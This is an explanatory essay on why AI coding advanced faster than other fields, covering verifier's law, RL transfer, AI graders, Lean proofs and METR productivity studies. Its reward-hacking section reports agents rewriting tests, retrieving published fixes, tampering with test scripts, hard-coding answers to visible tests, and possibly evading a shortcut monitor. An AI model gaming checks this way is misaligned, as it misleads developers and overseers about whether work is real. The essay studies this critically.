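In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalised from such cases to a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The check should also track quality closely and, ideally, rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

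Karpathy proposed a shorter list in a post that Willison (2025) quoted. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score them. These conditions cover the attempt as well as the scoring, which matters because even a perfect check is of little use if each attempt takes a month.

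Four kinds of work meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Work | Resettable | Efficient | Rewardable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, thousands of attempts can run at once | Mostly, by running tests |
| Writing an essay | Yes | Yes, an attempt takes seconds | Poorly, because readers disagree |
| Nursing a patient | No | No, recovery takes days or weeks | Partly, from health outcomes |
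| Managing a team | No | No, results may take years | Rarely |

Essay writing meets two of the conditions even more easily than coding does, but good essays are hard to reward reliably. Jason Wei points out that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and even a completely accurate essay may be dull. A second model could grade the essays, but training would then also favour whatever that model overrates.

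Nursing often has clear results, such as whether a patient fell or caught an infection. But a nurse can't return a patient to an earlier condition and try other approaches, and a failed attempt could injure someone. The results also depend heavily on the illness, so a good decision may be followed by a bad outcome. Management has all these problems, and people may also disagree about what the team should have achieved.

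Most occupations include both tasks that a program can check, such as calculating a drug dose or drawing up a staff rota, and tasks that require judgement, such as deciding which software to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction in an interview quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. He expects AI to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years, but is less certain about work like planning a Mars mission or writing a novel.

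Verifier's law is better treated as a rule of thumb. It predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, so any task that AI keeps failing could be dismissed as impossible. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to check, but almost all popular benchmarks are easy to check, so there are few hard-to-check ones for comparison.

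METR's comparison across fields is a somewhat better test of the law. Contest mathematics fits, since it is as easy to check as code and models improved at it rapidly. Computer use fits less well, because models were far behind there in 2025 even though programs can check many desktop tasks. Easy checking evidently helps, but a model also needs skills such as interpreting what is on the screen.

### New abilities or greater reliability

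Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If training only improves reliability, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@k for large k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Luck is a poor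 explanation for the similar results in programming, because code rarely passes a whole set of tests by accident. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

The way training scores are calculated may explain this. If a model never solves a problem, all its attempts get the same score, and it has no success to learn from. Training therefore mostly makes a model succeed more often at problems it could already sometimes solve, and it can crowd out unusual approaches that occasionally worked.

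For users, greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability. A model that fixes a bug 2% of the time has a 99% chance of fixing it at least once in 256 attempts (a measure called pass@256), but it will almost certainly fail on any single attempt. Training that raises the success rate to 80% makes the model useful, even though it barely changes pass@256.

To find where the improvement comes from, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model that solved 10.0% of 120 contest mathematics problems with a trained version that solved 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model start with "Alright" recovered 35%.

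So the trained model still had much in common with the original. It could nevertheless have learned a lot, because a few tokens can redirect everything that follows. Similarly, a weak chess player would play much better if a grandmaster chose their move at one or two critical moments.

There is weak evidence that training gives new abilities to agents, which can use what they find in one step to decide on the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a small model on questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the first, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The trained model gained five questions that the original had missed and lost one. If training had made no difference,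 a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

The same experiment gives better evidence about how to train models. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved 73 questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved all but one of those, plus nine others.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain a new skill by getting better at the simpler steps that make it up. This may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a programming job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such jobs, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes 82%. These figures are illustrative, since real agents can notice and repair mistakes. But they show how greater reliability on short steps can look like a new ability on long tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement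 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a carefully ordered series of tasks can take a model beyond its original limits.

The experiments by Yue, Zhang and Zhai all used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Zhai's agents searched for information instead of writing code. These results don't settle what the much larger training runs at leading laboratories add.

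### Reward hacking

Tests check only what their writers thought of. An agent could score 1 on the calendar test by returning the right hour for the one meeting the test checks and leaving all the others wrong. It could also score 1 by rewriting the test, or by finding the real fix online, since the project has already published it.

The group calculation can make this worse. If the only passing attempt out of eight is a cheat, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size. On tasks too hard for the model to solve honestly, cheating may be the only behaviour that training reinforces.

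The Qwen Team measured the problem while training the model Qwen-Turbo. A monitor examined the commands, edits and websites in each attempt and flagged shortcuts, such as opening the original pull request. After ordinary training, 28.57% of attempts on three versions of SWE-bench passed using a flagged shortcut, and 40.22% passed without one. When the team penalised flagged behaviour during training, passes using a shortcut fell to 0.56% and passes without a shortcut rose to 60.53%.

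The total pass rate, however, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Anyone who looked only at test results would have picked the model that cheated, although it solved far fewer problems honestly. The monitored model may also cheat more than the count shows, because the same monitor set the penalties and counted the cheating. Training could have taught the model shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The team tried to prevent this by regularly reviewing new attempts and adding patterns to the monitor's list.

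Some kinds of cheating worked better than others. In an environment where the team had already removed the most obvious leaks, attempts that retrieved the published solution passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts and 41.47% for those that tampered with the testing scripts. Only 4.32% of attempts involved retrieving the solution, but training tends to make this more common because it succeeds so often.

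Long projects are harder to check than single bugs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests.

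Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the parts work together would produce the same gap. Whatever the cause, passing the visible tests is much weaker evidence that a program works when the program is large.

Whether stronger models cheat more is less clear. In SpecBench, they had smaller gaps. But *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Naman Jain from the coding-tool company Cursor, found that newer Claude models looked up published fixes much more than an older one did. The different tasks may explain the different results. SpecBench rewards building a coherent program, which stronger models do better. Cursor used old bugs whose solutions were online, and stronger models are also better at finding those solutions.

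The Qwen Team argues that no fixed check can keep working as models improve. A stronger model can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Even if it never cheats, it eventually passes all the tests, and then every attempt gets the same score and training stops. Expert review covers much more of what users want, but experts can't review hundreds of thousands of attempts. Tests can be run on that many, but they cover only a small part of what makes software good.

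### Data, customers and developers

Coding also had advantages that don't depend on this training method, such as the amount of public code and the record of how people changed it. For SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues collected 4.6 million repositories and 24 million accepted pull requests, of which about 11 million remained after they removed automated and unsuitable ones. A typical pull request shows the problem, the code before and after the change, and the reviewers' comments. Few other professions publish anything similar. Law firms, for example, keep their drafts private, and a finished contract doesn't show why a lawyer changed a clause.

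This record helped models learn to code before laboratories trained them heavily using tests. DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, solved 49.2% with the same scaffold. The seven-point gain suggests that much of the early skill came from sources other than reinforcement learning. It doesn't show how much training on real repositories can add, because R1's training focused on mathematics and contest programming.

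Programming also takes place almost entirely in text. An agent can do a whole task through a command line, without aiming a mouse at buttons on a screen, and the error messages it gets back are text too.

Business customers gave laboratories a reason to keep investing. Companies already spend heavily on programmers, and their staff can quickly tell whether a coding tool saves them time. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. Cursor, which used to rely on other companies' models, now also trains its own and tests it on private code. Revenue from businesses can help explain why coding stayed ahead, but not how it got ahead, because the models had to be useful before many companies would pay for them.

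AI developers also use their own coding tools. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 work sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant. Another model judged from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people usually go straight to the next request when something works. Training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. To collect similar feedback on nursing or law, an AI company would have to find nurses or lawyers willing to use its tools every day.

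Laboratories have another reason to favour coding, because much of AI research is writing and running code. A better coding agent can speed up a laboratory's own experiments, while a better legal assistant mostly benefits the laboratory's customers.

### The nature of code or the choices of laboratories

These causes are hard to separate because laboratories invested most where the work already suited their methods. AI improved about as quickly at contest mathematics as at coding, even though contest mathematics has far fewer paying customers. This suggests that easy checking mattered more than revenue, but the comparison is imperfect because laboratories had other reasons to invest in mathematics, including its prestige as a test of reasoning.

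But code was not readily checkable from the start. For SWE-RL, in early 2025, Wei and colleagues compared the text of a model's fix with the text of the real one because they lacked environments in which to run the projects. A year later, the Qwen Team had more than 800,000 such environments. Open-source programmers had already written the tests for their own purposes, but the laboratories still had to make old software run again and remove faulty tasks.

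Jason Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or tests. The Qwen Team did this for web design, where tests can't determine whether a page looks good or is easy to use, by building a system that clicks through each page and judges what happens. When the team used this system to select training examples, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. In the same way, *MCP-Universe RL* extends training to tasks like placing orders and updating customer records.

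The balance therefore depends on which field is compared with coding. Accounting, data entry and much other office work could be done in resettable simulations with automatic checks. Coding's lead over these fields probably comes largely from where laboratories and open-source programmers put their effort, and similar investment could close much of the gap. Nursing and management differ from coding in ways that money can't easily change, because a laboratory can pay for a million copies of a repository but can't rerun a patient's recovery or a company's last five years.

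The nature of code probably explains most of coding's lead over physical work and over work with slow or disputed results, while investment explains more of its lead over other digital work. No study has given two fields equal investment and compared the results, so any exact split between the two causes would be a guess.

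## Whether skill in coding carries over to other work

Laboratories trained models heavily on code and mathematics because programs can check the answers. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked where else developers could automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much improvement in the graded fields would carry over to other fields.

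Toner thought AI would keep advancing rapidly only if developers found ways to grade other work automatically, such as legal or medical work, or if skill carried over without intensive training in each field. Automatic grading would let developers train models on other work as intensively as they do on code. Toner guessed that both would happen to some extent. Automatic grading would reach a few more fields, though only a small part of what people want from AI. Training on those fields would then make models learn so quickly that hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples would be enough in many others.

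Coding skill can also help with other work without either of these things happening. An agent that writes programs can use them to analyse sales figures or sort through a thousand documents, even if its training taught it nothing new about sales.

### Transfer from code to other subjects

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. The cleanest way to measure it is to take two copies of a model, train one on code, and test both on something else. Comparing commercial models doesn't work well, because each new model differs from the last in many ways and companies publish little about its training. One of Toner's examples is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. It earned strong reviews. OpenAI had trained the model behind it, o3, heavily on mathematics and code, but also on web browsing, so outsiders couldn't tell how much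 of its skill had carried over from mathematics and code.

SWE-RL, an early-2025 project by Wei and colleagues, came closer to a controlled test. The team used reinforcement learning to train a version of Llama 3 only on software issues, then tested it on mathematics, general knowledge and three kinds of programming exercise that the training hadn't covered. It improved in all five areas. Its mathematics score rose by about ten points when answers had to follow a strict format and about three when they didn't, while its general-knowledge score rose by well under one point. A second copy, trained on worked examples instead, got worse on average.

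Most of the apparent gain in mathematics came from better presentation, and very little carried over to questions that depend on knowing facts. One would expect this if the training mainly taught the model to work through problems carefully. DeepSeek-R1 improved at repairing real software after training on mathematics and contest programming, but this was transfer between more similar tasks.

Toner describes two habits that models seem to have learned from mathematics and code, and which should be useful almost anywhere. They break problems into smaller parts, and they sometimes detect a mistake, go back and try again. There were signs of a broader benefit even before this kind of training. In a 2022 comparison by Liang and colleagues, which Toner cites, models trained on code beat models trained on text at reasoning problems, including some written in ordinary language.

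However, going back to fix a mistake only helps a model that can recognise the mistake. A programmer gets an error message, but the writer of a weak argument may get no sign that anything is wrong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which models rated objections to philosophical and political positions. More capable models gave better ratings, but letting a model reason at length before answering typically didn't help. The models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it suggests that a style of reasoning that works for code may not work for everything.

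METR noted in January 2026 that a model's time horizon differs by orders of magnitude between fields. If everything the model learned from code carried over, its horizons would be similar. Some of the difference comes from skills like aiming a mouse, so it doesn't rule out a good deal of transfer.

### Code as a tool for other jobs

Suppose a lawyer has 400 contracts and wants to know which lack a clause limiting liability. A coding agent can write a short program that opens each file, extracts the text, searches for the clause and lists the contracts without one. It can fill in a spreadsheet the same way, editing the file directly instead of clicking through menus.

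The programming here is routine, but the legal part is difficult. A contract may limit liability without using that word, and a simple search will miss it. A lawyer who knows this will tell the agent what else to look for, or will notice that the list is suspiciously long.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of how people use a coding agent for such work. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each transcript by what the session was for, how much the user seemed to know about the task, the user's probable occupation and whether the session succeeded.

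Most sessions were still about software, with 56% devoted to writing, fixing or testing code and another 17% to running software. But over the seven months, the share devoted to data analysis and written documents roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

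In this study, expertise means knowledge of the particular task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case the script gets wrong.

The strictest measure of success requires firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Novices' sessions met it 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep mastery added little. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

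Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met the strict standard 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. When Anthropic also counted partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers by the strict standard, though perhaps only because they more often tell the agent when they have what they wanted.

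These numbers support the view that understanding the problem matters more than knowing how to program, but less firmly than they appear to. The study used occupation as a stand-in for programming skill, and a scientist or financial analyst who chooses to use Claude Code may program quite well. In a session about Rust, expertise in the task is itself a kind of programming knowledge. The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcript, so a user who checks the result and confirms that it is right will both look more expert and supply the evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, which rules out some other explanations but doesn't fix the problem of rating both from one transcript.

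The study is also limited as a measure of quality, because a market analysis or memo usually comes with no tests and can meet the strict standard only if the user confirms that it was good. Anthropic, which sells the product, couldn't see whether anyone later used the results. The study is therefore good evidence that people outside software can get working code from an agent, but weaker evidence that the analysis they do with it is sound. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI, the analysis failed even though the code worked.

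### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics was partly checkable from the start, because contest problems usually end in a number that a program can compare with the right answer. Proofs are much harder to grade. One unjustified step can ruin a hundred pages, and finding it may take an expert weeks. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids the problem by turning a proof into code. Here is a proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

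```
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line introduces four whole numbers and assumes that m is twice a and n is twice b. The second line states that m + n is twice another whole number, which means that m + n is even. The last line is the proof. It replaces m with 2 × a and n with 2 × b, then multiplies out 2 × (a + b) using a rule from Lean's library. Both sides of the equation are now 2 × a + 2 × b, so Lean accepts the proof. Without that rule, the two sides would still look different and Lean would report an error.

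A long proof consists of many such steps. Lean's kernel, a small program at its centre, checks each one against a few basic rules of logic. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the result without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it.

That made it possible to settle quickly whether AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on 20 November 2026. It ran to about 17.4 million lines of Lean, but the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. Shortening a proof suits an AI agent well because it can try any cut and use Lean to check immediately whether the proof still holds.

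Developers can use Lean in training as they use software tests, by rewarding the attempts it accepts. Lean is stricter than most tests, because a proof covers every case, while a program can pass a thousand tests and fail on the next input. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove. For a famous conjecture, the statement is a few lines long and many mathematicians can inspect it. For a claim about how a bank's software should behave, the statement could be long and contain mistakes of its own.

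AI's success in mathematics is poor evidence that skill at coding carries over to other fields by itself, because laboratories trained models on mathematics directly and Lean made proving theorems a form of programming. That success is much better evidence that AI can advance in a field once work there can be checked quickly and reliably.

Few fields have automatic checks as good as those for code. Toner points out that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Whether a series of reactions will produce a certain chemical is a matter of fact, but finding out takes a laboratory experiment. A poem has no single right answer, yet a program can easily check whether it has fourteen lines and avoids the letter E. Training that relies on automatic checks would therefore suit writing such a poem better than predicting the reactions, even though chemistry is the more exact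 subject.

### Scoring guides where no exact check exists

For work that no program can check exactly, developers can have another AI model grade the attempts. They can use a model that couldn't do the work well itself, much as people often judge work they couldn't do well. Toner, for example, claims no talent for design but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one.

A written scoring guide makes grading more consistent by dividing one vague judgement into several narrower ones. Suppose a guide for legal memos gives five points for the correct filing deadline, three for the leading court case and two for a clear recommendation. A memo with the deadline and the recommendation scores 0.7 out of 1, and a memo with only the court case scores 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the group calculation that laboratories use for code gives the first memo an advantage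 of +1 and the second −1. Because the guide gives partial credit, the model can learn that the first memo was better even if neither is good enough to send to a client.

The weakness is that the model learns whatever the grader rewards. A memo could earn all ten points and still contain a serious error that the guide doesn't mention. The grader may also give points for citing a plausible court case that doesn't exist. Toner regarded it as an empirical question whether an AI grader works for a given type of problem, and expected companies to try one on a great many types. An AI grader worked for the Qwen Team in web design, but it could test many features of a web page by clicking on them, which isn't possible with an argument.

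### Rating philosophical arguments

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset for questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by argument, such as whether free will exists. One of their examples of a question that doesn't fit this description is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. AI settled that question about a year later, but models are still worse than people at judging arguments.

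Each item in the dataset pairs a short position with an objection to it. Experts rate the objection on seven scales, including how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target and how much of it is correct. The idea is that people who disagree about a philosophical theory can often agree about whether a particular objection to it is good. Rating a short text usually takes 5 to 15 minutes, and experts discuss their larger disagreements.

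One position in the set is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which sounds clever but is wrong because that premise only describes what someone believes. Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. They gave scores between 0.95 and 1 to a better objection, that the second premise brings in the moral claim because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

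Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. It wrote that the premise describes a belief, but still called the objection effective. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Showing models examples got them to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of the mistakes but not all. A laboratory that used such a grader for training would reward models for objections that sound clever but miss the point.

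The dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 objections, according to Epoch AI. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating everything slightly too high doesn't lower the score, as long as the model's ratings rise and fall with the experts'. The highest realistic score is about 85, because the experts don't fully agree with one another. That estimate comes from around 50 objections that four to six people rated independently.

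METR (2026) used the dataset as one of five tasks in its September test of Claude Opus 5.5. The dataset is probably also the source of the argument-rating task in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Models did worse than people on that task.

The test may misstate the size of that gap. Cooper and colleagues deliberately added objections on which the best AI graders disagreed, along with some that those graders rated too highly. This makes the test more useful, but it also selects for mistakes that models make, with no similar selection for mistakes that people make. One expert, Emery Cooper, provided most of the original ratings, so a model could lose points for differing from Cooper's taste. But the dataset could also make models look better than they are, because objections written by models are mostly weak and the experts' own long ones are almost always strong. A model could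 therefore do well just by recognising the style.

### Designing evaluations

METR's other judgement task, designing new evaluations of AI systems, was closer to its own work. METR's researchers scored the models' designs. To do this task well, a model has to decide which ability is worth measuring, foresee how an AI system might cheat and make sure a high score would reflect that ability. No program can mark the result. METR chose the task because AI would need this kind of judgement to take over AI research.

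The Newsroom America article, which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, reported no useful designs. But it also quotes METR's description of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. A design might be competent enough to count as a reasonable attempt but not good enough for METR to want to run it. On that reading, the models improved noticeably within a year, which the headline finding omits, but had yet to produce anything of practical value.

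The steps from "clearly below" to "borderline above" don't give a growth rate that can be compared with the one for software. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

The same weakness appears within software research, so unfamiliar subjects can't be the only cause. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed before in METR's tests. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, to be a substantial step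 up from Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The main evidence was a contest to train a small language model, scored by training time. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### Which kinds of work benefit

The evidence that skill in coding carries over is strongest for work where code can do most of the job or check the result. Progress in coding already helps a lawyer who needs to search 400 contracts and a mathematician with a precise conjecture. But the lawyer still has to know what to search for, and better coding agents may not provide that knowledge.

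Evidence that training on code improves a model's judgement in other fields is much weaker. The gains in SWE-RL shrank quickly outside programming and mathematics, though that experiment used a model far less capable than today's. The progress on METR's design task is more interesting, because laboratories can't grade such work automatically. It fits Toner's guess that models trained on checkable problems would need only a modest number of examples to become good at other things. But it could also have happened because laboratories paid experts to write and grade many research tasks. If skill spreads from code, better coding models should soon bring better judgement in many fields at once. Progress will depend more on where laboratories spend money if experts have to teach each field separately, and it could take a long time in fields with few paying customers.

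## How coding scores compare with work delivered

An agent's code can pass every test and still not be worth keeping. Before a change is useful, someone has to read it, decide whether it belongs in the project and fix any problems the tests missed. Most coding benchmarks only check whether code passes tests, so their scores don't measure how much of this work is left for people.

### From passed tests to accepted code

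In the calendar example, an agent might fix the late meetings by copying forty lines from another file instead of calling the function already there. All the tests would pass, but the next programmer to change how the calendar handles dates would have to edit both copies. A maintainer (someone who decides what goes into an open-source project) would probably send the change back for that reason.

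METR compared test results with usable work in a study published in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR checked its code with the tests that human programmers had written for their own solutions. The agent's code passed on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then reviewed passing attempts as a maintainer would and found none that the project could accept unchanged. The code mostly worked, but it often lacked its own tests, had thin documentation or broke the project's style rules.

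The work still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing attempt up to standard, while people had taken about 80 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. Whether such an agent saves time overall depends on how much time its failures waste. If a programmer takes 10 minutes to discover that an attempt has failed and then does the task by hand, the average over all the tasks is about 66 minutes, a saving of 18%. If it takes 30 minutes to discover a failure, the average rises to 78 minutes and almost no time is saved.

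In March 2026, METR published a similar check on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the passing AI patches failed review.

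OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found the opposite fault, tests so narrow that they reject correct fixes. A SWE-bench score can therefore understate a model's ability to fix bugs and still overstate how often anyone would accept its fixes.

METR's result also doesn't mean that half of AI-written code is unfixable. The agents had one try and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally get objections and revise the patch. An agent could probably fix many of the style problems in a few minutes. Patches that broke other parts of the project are more serious, because a user may not find the damage until much later.

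### Whether developers finish sooner

A more direct test is to time programmers on their own tasks, allowing AI on only some of them. METR did this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

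The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

The developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its suggestions, most of which they rejected. They also knew their projects extremely well. The AI lacked this knowledge, as did METR's contractors, who were far slower than the maintainers of the code. A newcomer to the same projects might well have saved time by using the AI.

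The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers were experienced professionals, yet they thought AI had sped them up on tasks they had finished themselves, when it had slowed them down. That mistake matters more today than the slowdown, because much of the later evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people how much time they save.

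METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less. Neither result was statistically clear, since the intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models probably speed developers up meaningfully, and that the true effect was larger than the raw estimates.

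METR's reason is that the trial's design had stopped working. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving is only about 8%.

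Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents might work on three one-hour tasks in parallel and finish them all after 90 minutes. A trial that times each task separately would record a 50% slowdown, although the developer did three hours' work in half the time.

METR has since explored other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This analysis doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but a person or a model has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. The 2025 trial is a good reason to be careful with such estimates.

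### Why short tasks stay with people

METR's first time horizon results, in early 2025, gave the best models a 50% horizon of about an hour. In response, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing emails, since most take less than an hour to write.

One reason was that the estimate relied on a narrow range of tasks, nearly all related to software. Epoch AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that a similar analysis based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. By contrast, the best AI system at the time of the estimate completed only a little over 40% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld, which took people a median of about 112 seconds. By some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy could be done remotely, and software was a small part of those.

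Epoch AI's second reason was reliability. On the same curve, requiring a 99% success rate would cut the one-hour horizon to less than a minute. People fail too, which weakens this argument somewhat. But METR's contractors sometimes failed because they got bored, or because the payment scheme rewarded them for giving up early and starting another task. An employee who has to finish the job is likely to do better.

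The third reason was that real tasks involve other tasks. To answer an email about a possible job, an assistant has to know whether its user wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it has to know what the two people discussed. A writing test would measure only how well the assistant writes the reply, which is the easy part.

Bundling also explains why an AI system that can do short tasks can't necessarily do long ones. Any job can in principle be divided into one-second steps. But even if a system could do every step, someone would still have to choose the steps, remember why each one matters, and work out which one caused a bad result.

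Epoch AI didn't estimate how much each reason matters, and it acknowledged that people might be underusing the tools. The evidence for underuse was mixed. In one survey it cited, 27% of respondents never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, while 14% said they didn't know how to use them.

Bundling now best explains why email is hard to automate. Models write fluently and can complete tasks that take people far longer than an hour, but a model without access to its user's plans still can't decide whether to accept an invitation. Access to calendars and past messages will solve part of this problem, but people share some of what they need to know at work only in person.

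### OpenAI's records of delegated research

AI laboratories are unusually favourable places to use coding agents, because the staff know the tools well, much of the work is code, and the agents can often read the relevant files. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them.

In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents had become much more useful, but most tasks in both groups still needed human help or failed.

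No fixed set of tests could grade such varied work. OpenAI described its original method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent reviewed the records of each session and classified the outcome. OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not match exactly.

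Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes can change a reported success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear sessions may also be the ones whose results can't be checked quickly, such as an analysis whose conclusion nobody has confirmed yet. If agents do worse on those, the published rate is too high.

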